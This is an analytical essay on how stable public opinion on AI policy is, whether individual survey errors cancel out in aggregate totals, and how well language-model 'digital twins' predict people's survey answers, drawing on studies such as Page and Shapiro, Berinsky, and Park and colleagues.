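General worry about AI looks fairly settled among people who have an opinion. Views on policy are more mixed. In the Annenberg survey, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65 per cent in the spring and 68 per cent in the summer, a difference that could be due to chance. Majorities of both parties held this view. These results suggest steady public demand for more regulation, but the centre did not publish a correlation between people's spring and summer answers to this question, so many people could have changed their answers in opposite directions.

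Only 1 per cent were unsure whether the government had done too little or too much. When the spring survey asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33 per cent were unsure. People may have a feeling about regulation without having considered who should regulate. But the published results do not show whether both questions offered "not sure" as an option, and offering it can alone add 20 points or more to the share who say they are unsure.

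Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the two interviews. It rose by 12.5 percentage points among people who took part in both, so a different mix of respondents cannot explain the increase. Random answering would not produce such a large shift in one direction either. Opposition grew by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so whatever people heard or read in those four months did not drive the parties apart, although the nanotechnology experiment might have led us to expect that it would. Individuals' answers were moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.55 between the two interviews, but the overall rise in opposition shows that public opinion was clearly not settled.

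None of these figures shows what people think of a particular rule for AI companies, such as requiring a licence to develop powerful models or pausing their development. Someone who wants more regulation could support both or neither. They might also base their answer on the word itself, since "licence" may bring to mind doctors and drivers, and "pause" sounds temporary. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether they agreed that AI requires regulation, a statement that anyone who wants any rule at all can accept.

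More specific questions can lose their detail when researchers combine the answers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for banning advanced AI by averaging people's agreement with three proposals: a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, a global ban on the data centres that could train it, and a global ban on developing sentient AI. As with the averaged economic questions, this hides differences in people's support for each proposal. On the seven-point scale, a woman who strongly supports the first two bans and strongly opposes the third scores 5, the same as a man who mildly agrees with all three because he is uneasy about technology in general.

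## Whether individual instability cancels out in totals

The share of Americans who told the Annenberg survey that the government had done too little to regulate AI was almost the same in spring and summer 2026, although many respondents may have changed their answers in between. This pattern is common. In 1985 the political scientist Ronald Inglehart found that people often gave different answers when interviewed a second time about their basic social and political goals, but the totals barely changed.

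In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once, using hundreds of American surveys from 1935 onwards. On 58 per cent of these questions, the total moved by less than 6 percentage points, the smallest change they could confidently distinguish from sampling error. Opinion swung rapidly back and forth on only 31 of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to reveal such swings. They concluded that the public as a whole has real and mostly sensible policy preferences, even if many of its members answer erratically.

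### The cancellation argument

The usual explanation is that individual errors cancel out in a large sample. It rests on these premises:

- Each person has a lasting preference, and each answer is that preference plus an error.
- Over many interviews, a person's errors average zero.
- One person's errors are unrelated to another's.

In any one poll, some people will then answer too favourably and others too unfavourably by about the same amount, so the average answer will be close to the average preference. In another version, which Converse set out in 1990, some people have no preference, but their random answers cancel out, leaving the views of people who do have one. Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, points out that social scientists widely accepted this reasoning with little direct evidence that it held in real surveys.

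The argument works best for averages on a scale. Druckman and Leeper (2011), in *Is Public Opinion Stable?*, give the example of someone whose true support for a law is about 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and who answers 5 in one survey and 6 in another. Errors like these can cancel. On a yes-or-no question they can't fully cancel unless opinion is evenly split, because a supporter's only possible mistake is to answer as an opponent, and vice versa. If 80 per cent of people support a law and everyone misreports their view 22.6 per cent of the time, as in the earlier error model, the poll will show only 66 per cent in favour. Supporters outnumber opponents four to one, so more mistakes turn support into opposition than the reverse.

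People with no view can distort the result even more. Suppose that 30 per cent of the public have real views on a law and favour it by 80 to 20, while the other 70 per cent improvise. If *f* is the share with real views, *s* is support among them and *q* is support among the improvised answers, the poll will show:

*fs* + (1 − *f*)*q*

| How the 70 per cent answer | Poll result, for and against |
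|---|---|
| They toss coins | 59–41 |
| They lean 65–35 in favour | 69.5–30.5 |
| They lean 65–35 against | 48.5–51.5 |

The coin-tossers cancel each other out, with 35 people in every 100 saying "yes" and 35 saying "no". But the poll still counts them, so a lead of 60 points among people with real views shrinks to 18. The smaller the issue public, the more the lead shrinks. If only 20 per cent had views, roughly Converse's figure for power and housing, the lead would be 12 points, or 56 to 44.

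Increasing the sample from 1,000 people to 100,000 reduces the margin of error from about 3 points to about 0.3, but both polls will centre on 59 per cent. The poll will still show a majority for the law as long as the improvised answers are close to even. If everyone has just heard something that makes the law sound bad, and the improvised answers lean against it by 65 to 35, the poll will show a majority against it.

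### What steady totals show

A steady total is weak evidence of real preferences, because a large group of people answering by coin toss would also produce one. Page and Shapiro reply that coin tosses would always give an even split, whereas real results range from near ties to lopsided majorities. A lopsided result limits how many people could be tossing coins. If 80 per cent of a sample take one side, coin-tossers can make up at most 40 per cent of it, since half of them would choose the other side. With a majority of 59 per cent, however, up to 82 per cent could be tossing coins. These limits assume that improvised answers split evenly between the two sides.

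Random answers can make public opinion look steadier than the real opinions within it. In the coin-tossing example, if support among people with real views falls from 80 to 60 per cent, total support falls only 6 points, from 59 to 53 per cent, which is the smallest change that Page and Shapiro would count. Opinion among people with real views could therefore have shifted fairly far on some of the questions where they found no significant change.

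### Do improvised answers lean?

In Hill and Kriesi's Swiss panel, opinion holders were narrowly against speed limits, while vacillating changers leaned slightly in favour. Together, the two groups were almost exactly tied, so the changers' improvised answers offset the opinion holders' narrow majority against the limits.

Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the pull towards 50 per cent directly. In late 2022 they asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave a random half of them a "don't know" option. That half chose "don't know" or skipped the question 15 per cent of the time. The other half could also skip, but did so only 10 out of 19,240 times. One participant, who had said "don't know" about the federal estate tax and later had to choose a side, wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore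 invalid".

If the extra answers were coin tosses, majorities should have been smaller without the "don't know" option. They were 1 point smaller on average, which was not statistically significant. But even if everyone who wanted to say "don't know" had tossed a coin, a two-thirds majority would have shrunk by only about 2.5 points. The experiment also can't detect people who improvise an answer when they could say "don't know".

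The effect was larger among the 18 per cent of people who answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly. Of those in this group who took a side on the estate tax, 39 per cent wanted to keep it when "don't know" was available, compared with about half when it was not. If half the group would have said "don't know" but had instead chosen a side at random, support would have risen only to 44.5 per cent, so people forced to choose may have leaned towards keeping the tax. The estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

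On three of the eight issues, the answers of the least informed people did not tend towards an even split. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that these people may have relied on a simple rule or whatever consideration came to mind, as Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict. Such answers could lean either way.

### Simulating an informed public

Another way to test cancellation is to estimate what people would say if they knew more. Larry Bartels did this in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), using surveys from the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated how political knowledge related to voting among people with similar social and demographic characteristics, then calculated how each person would have voted if fully informed.

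On average, a person's actual probability of voting for a candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from the one simulated for them as a fully informed voter. If these differences had been independent and equally likely to favour either side, they would have almost cancelled out in the national total. Instead, incumbent presidents did nearly 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats nearly 2 points better. Bartels says in *How smart is the American voter?* that people's actual choices fell about halfway between their fully informed choices and coin flips. Coin flips would help whichever candidate informed voters liked less, so a consistent advantage for incumbents suggests that some of the errors were biased, perhaps towards the more familiar name.

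Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied a similar method to policy questions from 1988 and 1992. He concluded that polls often misrepresent the mix of opinions in a society, partly because some groups know much more about politics than others. In the 1992 survey, the best-informed quarter of respondents answered an average of 15.6 of 18 factual questions correctly, while the least informed quarter averaged 2.5.

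Uneven knowledge can reverse a majority even if every improvised answer is a fair coin toss. Suppose that 60 in 100 people have low incomes, and that half of them have views on a welfare policy, which they favour by 70 to 30. The other half toss coins. The remaining 40 people have high incomes, all have views, and 30 per cent of them are in favour. The poll will show:

(30 × 0.70) + (30 × 0.50) + (40 × 0.30) = 48 in favour

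If the coin-tossers had the same mix of views as the other people on low incomes, 54 would be in favour. *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* reports this kind of distortion. Ill-informed people answered more randomly and said "no opinion" more often. Well-informed people tend to be affluent, so the totals overstated support for conservative economic policies.

The figure of 54 assumes that knowledge explains why well-informed people differ politically from others of the same age, income and religion. Critics of these simulations reject that assumption. Well-informed people may also differ in personality and values, and those differences may explain their politics better than their knowledge does. If so, the simulation describes a public with different personalities and values, not the same public with more information.

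Experiments that give information to randomly chosen people avoid this problem, and the ones on nanotechnology and carbon capture found little change in average opinion. But a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for years of following politics. An informed opinion is also not the same as a settled one, since people can hold firm views based on false beliefs. Bartels and Althaus therefore provide evidence that individual errors do not fully cancel, but not that the errors come from nonattitudes.

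### Whose views disappear

Polls could avoid forced answers by offering "don't know" and leaving out the people who choose it. This gives an accurate total only if those people would have divided the same way as everyone else.

*The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (Berinsky, 1999) reports evidence that individual errors would not cancel out in totals on a sensitive subject. A 1992 American survey asked whether the federal government should make sure that Black and white children went to the same schools. Interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, and 35.3 per cent did not give one. Berinsky suspected that some of them opposed the policy but did not want to seem racist.

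To test this, Berinsky jointly modelled whether a person gives an opinion and which side the person takes. If the two decisions are unrelated, the unmeasured influences on one should not correlate with those on the other. They correlated positively, and the estimate was almost three times its standard error. People who gave an opinion were therefore more likely to support the policy than otherwise similar people who did not, so the poll overstated support.

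Suppose that 64 in 100 people answer such a question and split evenly, while the 36 who stay silent would have opposed the policy by two to one. The poll will show 50 per cent in favour, but the figure for all 100 people is 44 per cent (32 + 12).

Berinsky's correction relies on a model of the opinions people did not express, so its result could be wrong if the model is wrong. But a similar correction predicted the racially charged 1989 New York mayoral election better than the raw polls did. That is good evidence for using the correction on questions about race, but little evidence for using it on the estate tax, where people have less reason to hide their views.

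People may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to embarrassment. LSE (2023) reports that lower-income Americans are more reluctant to express political opinions in surveys. Leaving out "don't know" answers would then give more weight to people with higher incomes, even on subjects that aren't awkward.

### How a total stays still while people move

Druckman and Leeper offer three reasons why totals can be steadier than individual opinions. Random measurement error can cancel out, at least when answers are given on a scale. Researchers who study persuasion often choose obscure issues because opinions on them are easy to change. Pollsters tend to ask about prominent issues while those issues are in the news, when people's attitudes are likely to be strong. The questions that Page and Shapiro collected may therefore make the public look steadier than it is on the many policies pollsters never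 ask about.

The third reason is that opposing messages can offset each other. Druckman and Leeper illustrate this with a 2009 experiment by Druckman and Dennis Chong on the Patriot Act, an American law that expanded surveillance after the September 11 attacks. The researchers interviewed about 1,300 people twice, roughly ten days apart, and asked their opinions each time. At each interview, some people read arguments about stopping terrorism, some read arguments about civil liberties, and others read both or neither. The researchers also led some people to form weak opinions in the first interview and others to form strong ones.

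People with weak opinions moved towards whichever argument they had read most recently. Yet their average support on a seven-point scale barely changed, from 4.40 in the first interview to 4.38 in the second, because the researchers had shown the opposing arguments to similar numbers of people. People with strong opinions changed less individually, but they held on to a position that the first argument had influenced, so their consistency does not show that they had a settled view before the study.

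This balance isn't guaranteed outside an experiment. The two arguments about the Patriot Act appeared almost equally often in the *New York Times* between 2001 and 2005, which may help explain why public support for the law changed little. But Page and Shapiro found that statements by experts and news commentators often preceded very large changes in public opinion, and they could not tell whether people had weighed the evidence or just followed the experts. When most people hear the same message, their errors are no longer independent. Errors can also lean in one direction without a shared message. For example, the raters who judged requests to AI systems inconsistently gave lower average harm scores than the consistent raters.

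### Which claims survive

A large margin in a poll is a fairly reliable sign of which side has the majority among people who already have views, since improvised answers would have to lean heavily the other way to reverse that majority. As the welfare example shows, it may still differ from the majority that would exist if everyone had views.

Totals can still show trends in opinion if the share of people who improvise, and the way they lean, stay about the same between polls. Page and Shapiro could link nearly all of the 556 significant changes they found to events, new information or gradual social change, which would be unlikely if the totals were mostly noise. Erikson (2012), in *Public Opinion at the Macro Level*, likewise argues that American politics looks more rational and predictable in the aggregate. But news coverage can also move the total by giving more people a view. If the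 share with real views rises from 30 to 60 per cent, and they still favour the law by 80 to 20 while everyone else splits evenly, total support rises from 59 to 68 per cent even though nobody who already had a view has changed it.

A ranking of policies by popularity is reliable only if similar shares of people have views on each one. Suppose that 30 per cent have views on one policy and favour it by 80 to 20, while 80 per cent have views on another and favour it by 65 to 35. If everyone else tosses a coin, the first policy will get 59 per cent support in the poll and the second 62 per cent, the reverse of their order among people with views.

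When some people answer at random, a poll's total does not show the exact level of firm support. A result of 59 per cent could mean that 59 per cent of the public firmly support a law, or that 24 per cent do and another 35 per cent said "yes" by chance. An AI aggregator that correctly predicted everyone's answers and added them up would report 59 per cent in either case.

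## What AI systems recover when they predict people's opinions

An AI system could predict most people's survey answers without learning what any of them want. How much this matters depends on what its designers are trying to recover. There are at least three possible targets:

- The current answer is the one a person would give if someone asked today.
- The usual tendency is how often the person would choose each option over many occasions.
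- The considered answer is the one the person would give after a stated procedure, such as reading a briefing and discussing it for a day.

The woman in the Michigan sample answers "government" 70 per cent of the time. A system could estimate that tendency exactly and still predict some of her current answers wrongly. It could also have no information about what she would conclude after a weekend studying electricity supply.

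| Why answers change | Current answer | Usual tendency | Considered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have no attitude | Exists only once someone asks | A habit of answering, such as agreeing out of politeness | The procedure would create it |
| The question measures a stable attitude badly | The attitude plus an error | Usually reveals the attitude | The same attitude, unless new information changes it |
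| People construct an opinion each time | Depends on what comes to mind | Depends on the situations in which people answer | Depends on the procedure |
| Choice is partly random | Only a probability until the person chooses | Exists, and reflects the person's beliefs | Also a probability, perhaps a different one |
| People change their minds | Exists | Exists only for the period between changes | May differ from one year to the next |

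Every account of survey response allows that people have some usual tendency in how they answer, so that tendency is the natural target for a system trained on past answers. But if a person has no attitude on the issue, the tendency describes only how that person handles questionnaires. A person's considered answer is undefined until someone specifies the procedure for considering the question, and two reasonable procedures could lead the same person to different answers.

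### Predicting one person's answers

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared how well a language model predicted people's answers with how consistently those people answered the same questions twice. An AI voice interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives, work, health and politics. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire and economic games, and repeated all of these two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model each person's transcript and told it to answer as that person would. They did not score questions that the interview had already asked in similar words.

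The early simulations, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, became known for matching people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as people matched their own answers when asked again. The researchers have since rebuilt the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. The table shows how often each method gave the same answer as the person on 150 survey questions.

| Method | Accuracy |
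|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude, with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Claude, with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude, with both | 72.8% |
| Decision trees, an older statistical method | 72.6% |
| A smaller language model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

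Dividing by people's own consistency makes weak predictions look strong. Predicting the most common answer for everyone uses no information about any individual, yet it scores 75 per cent on this measure (59.3/79.5). Claude with both sources scores 92 per cent. Its improvement over the most common answer is about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency (13.5 of 20.2 points).

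This substantial gain comes from information about the individual. When the researchers trained the smaller model with only demographic details about each person, its accuracy fell from 75.2 to 62.2 per cent. The decision trees did as well as Claude, but they had to learn from about 840 other people's answers to each question. Claude has the advantage on questions that nobody has asked before because it doesn't need those answers.

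### Digital twins and new questions

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that is given one real person's data and told to answer as that person. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published the data for making twins of 2,058 Americans, who answered 500 questions over several weeks in early 2025 and then answered 88 of them again. The twins were 71.7 per cent accurate on those 88, compared with 81.7 per cent for people's own repeated answers.

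These figures cannot be compared with those of Park and colleagues, because a near miss on a scale received most of the credit. A twin that answered 6 when the person had answered 5 on a seven-point scale would score 83 per cent. Random guessing alone scored 59.2 per cent, which is 72 per cent of people's own consistency.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) put new questions to 1,784 of the same people and to their digital twins. Their 19 studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

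| What the model had about each person | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The full set of answers improved accuracy over demographics, but not by a statistically significant amount. It did more to improve the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers, but the correlation was still low, at 0.20. The twins' average answers were also off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that averaging the answers of ten people would be about as accurate.

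The difference in tasks may explain why the two projects' results seem to conflict. Park and colleagues predicted answers to one survey from other answers to the same survey, or from interviews that covered similar ground. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects far from the original questionnaire, which consisted mostly of personality and ability tests. Park and colleagues' data also had little to do with the economic games, where interviews and survey answers made predictions no more accurate than demographics did. How well a system predicts someone's view of a new policy may therefore depend on how much its data reveal about the person's views on related matters.

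### Why people's own consistency is not a ceiling

It seems natural to suppose that no system can predict people better than they predict themselves. But someone's earlier answer is a poor predictor of their next one if both contain noise. Two populations that fit the 23 per cent reversal rate found by Jenke and King show the difference:

| | Everyone gives their usual answer 87% of the time | 46% toss coins and 54% never waver |
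|---|---|---|
| Two answers from the same person agree | 77% | 77% |
| Best possible accuracy for one answer | 87% | 77% |
| Best accuracy divided by consistency | 112% | 100% |
| People who lean towards one side | 100% | 54% |

In general, someone who gives their usual answer with probability *p* gives matching answers on two occasions with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Always predicting the usual answer is right with probability *p*, which is higher by:

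*p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

At 87 per cent, the difference is 9.6 percentage points. It disappears only for people who never waver and people who toss coins.

A system could therefore predict people's answers as reliably as people repeat them, even in a population where nearly half have no opinion. It could also do this where everyone leans one way, yet still fall almost ten points short of the best possible accuracy. Predicting answers more reliably than people repeat them would show that some answers vary around a lean. But that lean could come from politeness or a lopsided set of considerations as easily as from a stored opinion.

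The same reasoning gives a range for the best possible score in Park and colleagues' study. On the 52 questions with two options, people repeated their answer 88.4 per cent of the time. If their two answers were independent and nobody's tendency changed, perfect knowledge of everyone's tendency would give an accuracy between 88.4 and 93.8 per cent. The lower figure applies if all the inconsistency came from people answering as if by coin toss, and the higher figure if it were spread evenly across all answers. The smaller trained model scored 86.1 per cent, which is 2 to 8 points below the limit. The limit would be lower if some people remembered their first answers. Park and colleagues suspect this happened, because answers were steadier over the two weeks than earlier estimates of the questions' reliability would predict.

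### Simulated people are too steady

Jenke and King checked whether bots might have contaminated their human sample by using Claude to simulate 1,500 respondents who matched it on characteristics such as age, race, education, party and 2024 vote. The simulated respondents took the same survey, with its repeated questions, and changed their answers far less often than the humans did. A sample full of such bots would therefore have given much more consistent answers than the human sample did.

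Park and colleagues found something similar when they ran their simulations of 200 people twice. Claude, given both the interviews and the survey answers, repeated 95 per cent of its answers, while the people repeated 80 per cent of theirs. But in a separate test on 100 people, the older GPT-4o simulations repeated 79 per cent of their answers, against 81 per cent for the people. Both models had the same interviews, so the difference in consistency must have come from the models and the researchers' instructions.

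Developers can also directly adjust how consistent a model's answers are. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness a language model uses when it chooses its words, and at a temperature of zero the model nearly always produces its most likely answer. Toubia and colleagues used zero for all but one version of their twins. They used 0.7 for that version, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. So if a simulation gives the same answer every time, that isn't evidence that the person would too.

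### How a system supplies an opinion that a person lacks

One way a system can misstate overall opinion is by rounding each person's probability to a single answer. Suppose that each of 100 people has a 60 per cent chance of supporting a policy on any given day. A system that gives its best guess for each person will record all 100 as supporters. Each guess has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but the predicted total is 100 per cent support when a poll would find about 60 per cent.

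Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5 per cent chance of killing them to avoid a flu with a 10 per cent chance of doing so. About 45 per cent refused both times the researchers asked, but only 4 per cent of their AI twins did. People were divided over which of two lotteries to choose, but every twin picked the safer one. When betting repeatedly on uncertain outcomes, the twins always followed the rule that wins most often, while only about 30 per cent of people did. The twins thus did not reproduce the kind of random choice that Jenke and King consider part of being human.

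Rounding can't explain every difference between the models' answers and people's, because the models also have their own biases. About 45 per cent of people supported more deportations, while 74 per cent of their digital twins opposed them. Toubia and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble reflecting conservative views and may express more trust in doctors than people do.

A system can also fill a gap by inferring an opinion from someone's general outlook. Park and colleagues' simulations answered all the political questions on the later survey, although in the interviews people had stated their answer to only 2 per cent of them, and stated or implied it for 26 per cent. Claude judged, for example, that one person's remark, "I am very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations", implied a view on the death penalty. That is a reasonable guess, but it would be the same whether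 the person had thought about the death penalty for years or not at all.

Such guesses make people look more ideological than they are. The average correlation between people's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 in the human sample, 0.38 in the simulations given interviews and survey answers, and 0.57 in those given only demographics. Some of this excess arises because the predictions lack noise, since the decision trees also made answers to different questions too closely related, but the simulations exaggerated these relationships more.

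The simulations picked up views that set people apart from others like them. They agreed with the real person more often than with a prediction based on demographics, by 3.6 percentage points. Among answers that people repeated two weeks later, the gap was 7.6 points. Selecting repeated answers removes some noise, which would widen the gap, but simulations that only reproduced stereotypes would have shown no gap.

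These studies provide less evidence about whether a system can detect when someone has no opinion. All 88 questions that Toubia and colleagues used to score the twins had two options or a numerical answer, so they did not test whether twins could predict "don't know". A twin that assigned a made-up opinion to someone who would rather not have answered could score as well as one that identified a real preference.

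The combined simulations also matched the whole sample less closely than an old survey did. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the public 2022 General Social Survey on 132 shared questions. On average, 7 per cent of the old survey's answers would have had to change to match the participants', compared with 11 per cent for the best Claude simulations. The old survey was much worse at predicting individuals, with 56 per cent accuracy compared with 72 per cent for the simulations. If a recent survey already covers a question, an aggregator that needs only the total should use that survey.

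### Letting an AI system answer for people

In 2018 César Hidalgo, then at the MIT Media Lab, proposed giving every citizen a software agent that would learn their views and vote on legislation for them. Peng and colleagues mention other proposed uses for digital twins, including negotiating, working and dating on a person's behalf. So far, researchers have mostly used simulated people to study policies rather than to vote on them. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills would evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. It cites an earlier study of vaccine hesitancy in which agents based on census data sometimes acted inconsistently with their assigned demographics.

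Supporters of AI proxies can answer complaints about inaccuracy by pointing out that people also misreport their own leanings. If everyone gives their usual answer 87 per cent of the time, a single survey will misclassify 13 per cent of people, while a proxy that had learned everyone's usual answer would misclassify nobody. This is a good argument if people have such leanings, but it does not apply to those who answer at random, because they have no leaning to recover.

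Another argument for proxies is that they cost less to question than people. Park and colleagues estimate that simulating one person's 244 answers costs $1.91 at list prices, while they paid each participant $30 for the second round of questions. A proxy could therefore respond to every new proposal. Asking a panel of people that often would be too expensive and would tire them. But the $1.91 doesn't include the cost of the original interview, and the proxy would need new data whenever the person's views changed.

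Supporters can also argue that people would stay in control because they could check and overrule the proxy's answers. This would catch some mistakes, but it is a weaker safeguard for people without settled views, who may accept whatever answer the proxy gives, as many people accepted false answers in the Swedish experiments.

Park and colleagues, some of whom have founded or own shares in companies that simulate people, write that their findings "do not establish that simulated observations can, or should, replace human observations". *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) criticizes the benchmarks for measuring how well digital twins predict answers but not how many human interviews they could replace.

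### Checks on a proxy

Developers could start by asking some of the people a proxy represents the same questions more than once. As with the human surveys, two or three answers from each person would not be enough to tell the two populations above apart. Over four interviews, 57.3 per cent of people in the population where everyone leans would never change their answer, compared with 59.8 per cent in the one with coin-tossers.

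A proxy could also report probabilities instead of a single answer. When Park and colleagues asked their simulations of 200 people for probabilities, the results were well calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the answers rated 70 per cent likely were correct. Park and colleagues also scored the probabilities on a scale where 0 means no better than quoting the whole sample's split of answers and 1 means perfect. Simulations given interviews and survey answers scored 0.28, and those given only demographics scored 0.03.

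A calibrated probability can reflect differences between people or inconsistency within each person. Suppose a proxy gives each of 100 similar people a 70 per cent chance of supporting a policy. If 70 of them always support it and 30 never do, the proxy needs more data to tell them apart. But if each person supports it 70 per cent of the time, more data will not help. The forecasts are equally well calibrated in both cases, so developers would need repeated answers from the same people to find out which is true.

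Proxies also need a way to record that someone has no opinion. Developers could test this by offering real people "I haven't thought about it" as an answer and checking whether the proxy leaves the same people's votes blank. They could then publish the number of blanks next to the totals. A result of 30 per cent for, 20 per cent against and 50 per cent blank would give a government very different information from a result of 60 to 40, although the ratio of support to opposition is the same.

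To test whether a proxy gives people's considered answers, its developers would have to take a sample of people through the stated procedure and compare their answers afterward with the proxy's predictions. The teams led by Park, Toubia and Peng all scored their systems against answers that people gave without such a procedure. A twin could predict those answers perfectly and still be wrong about what the same person would want after a day of reading and discussion.
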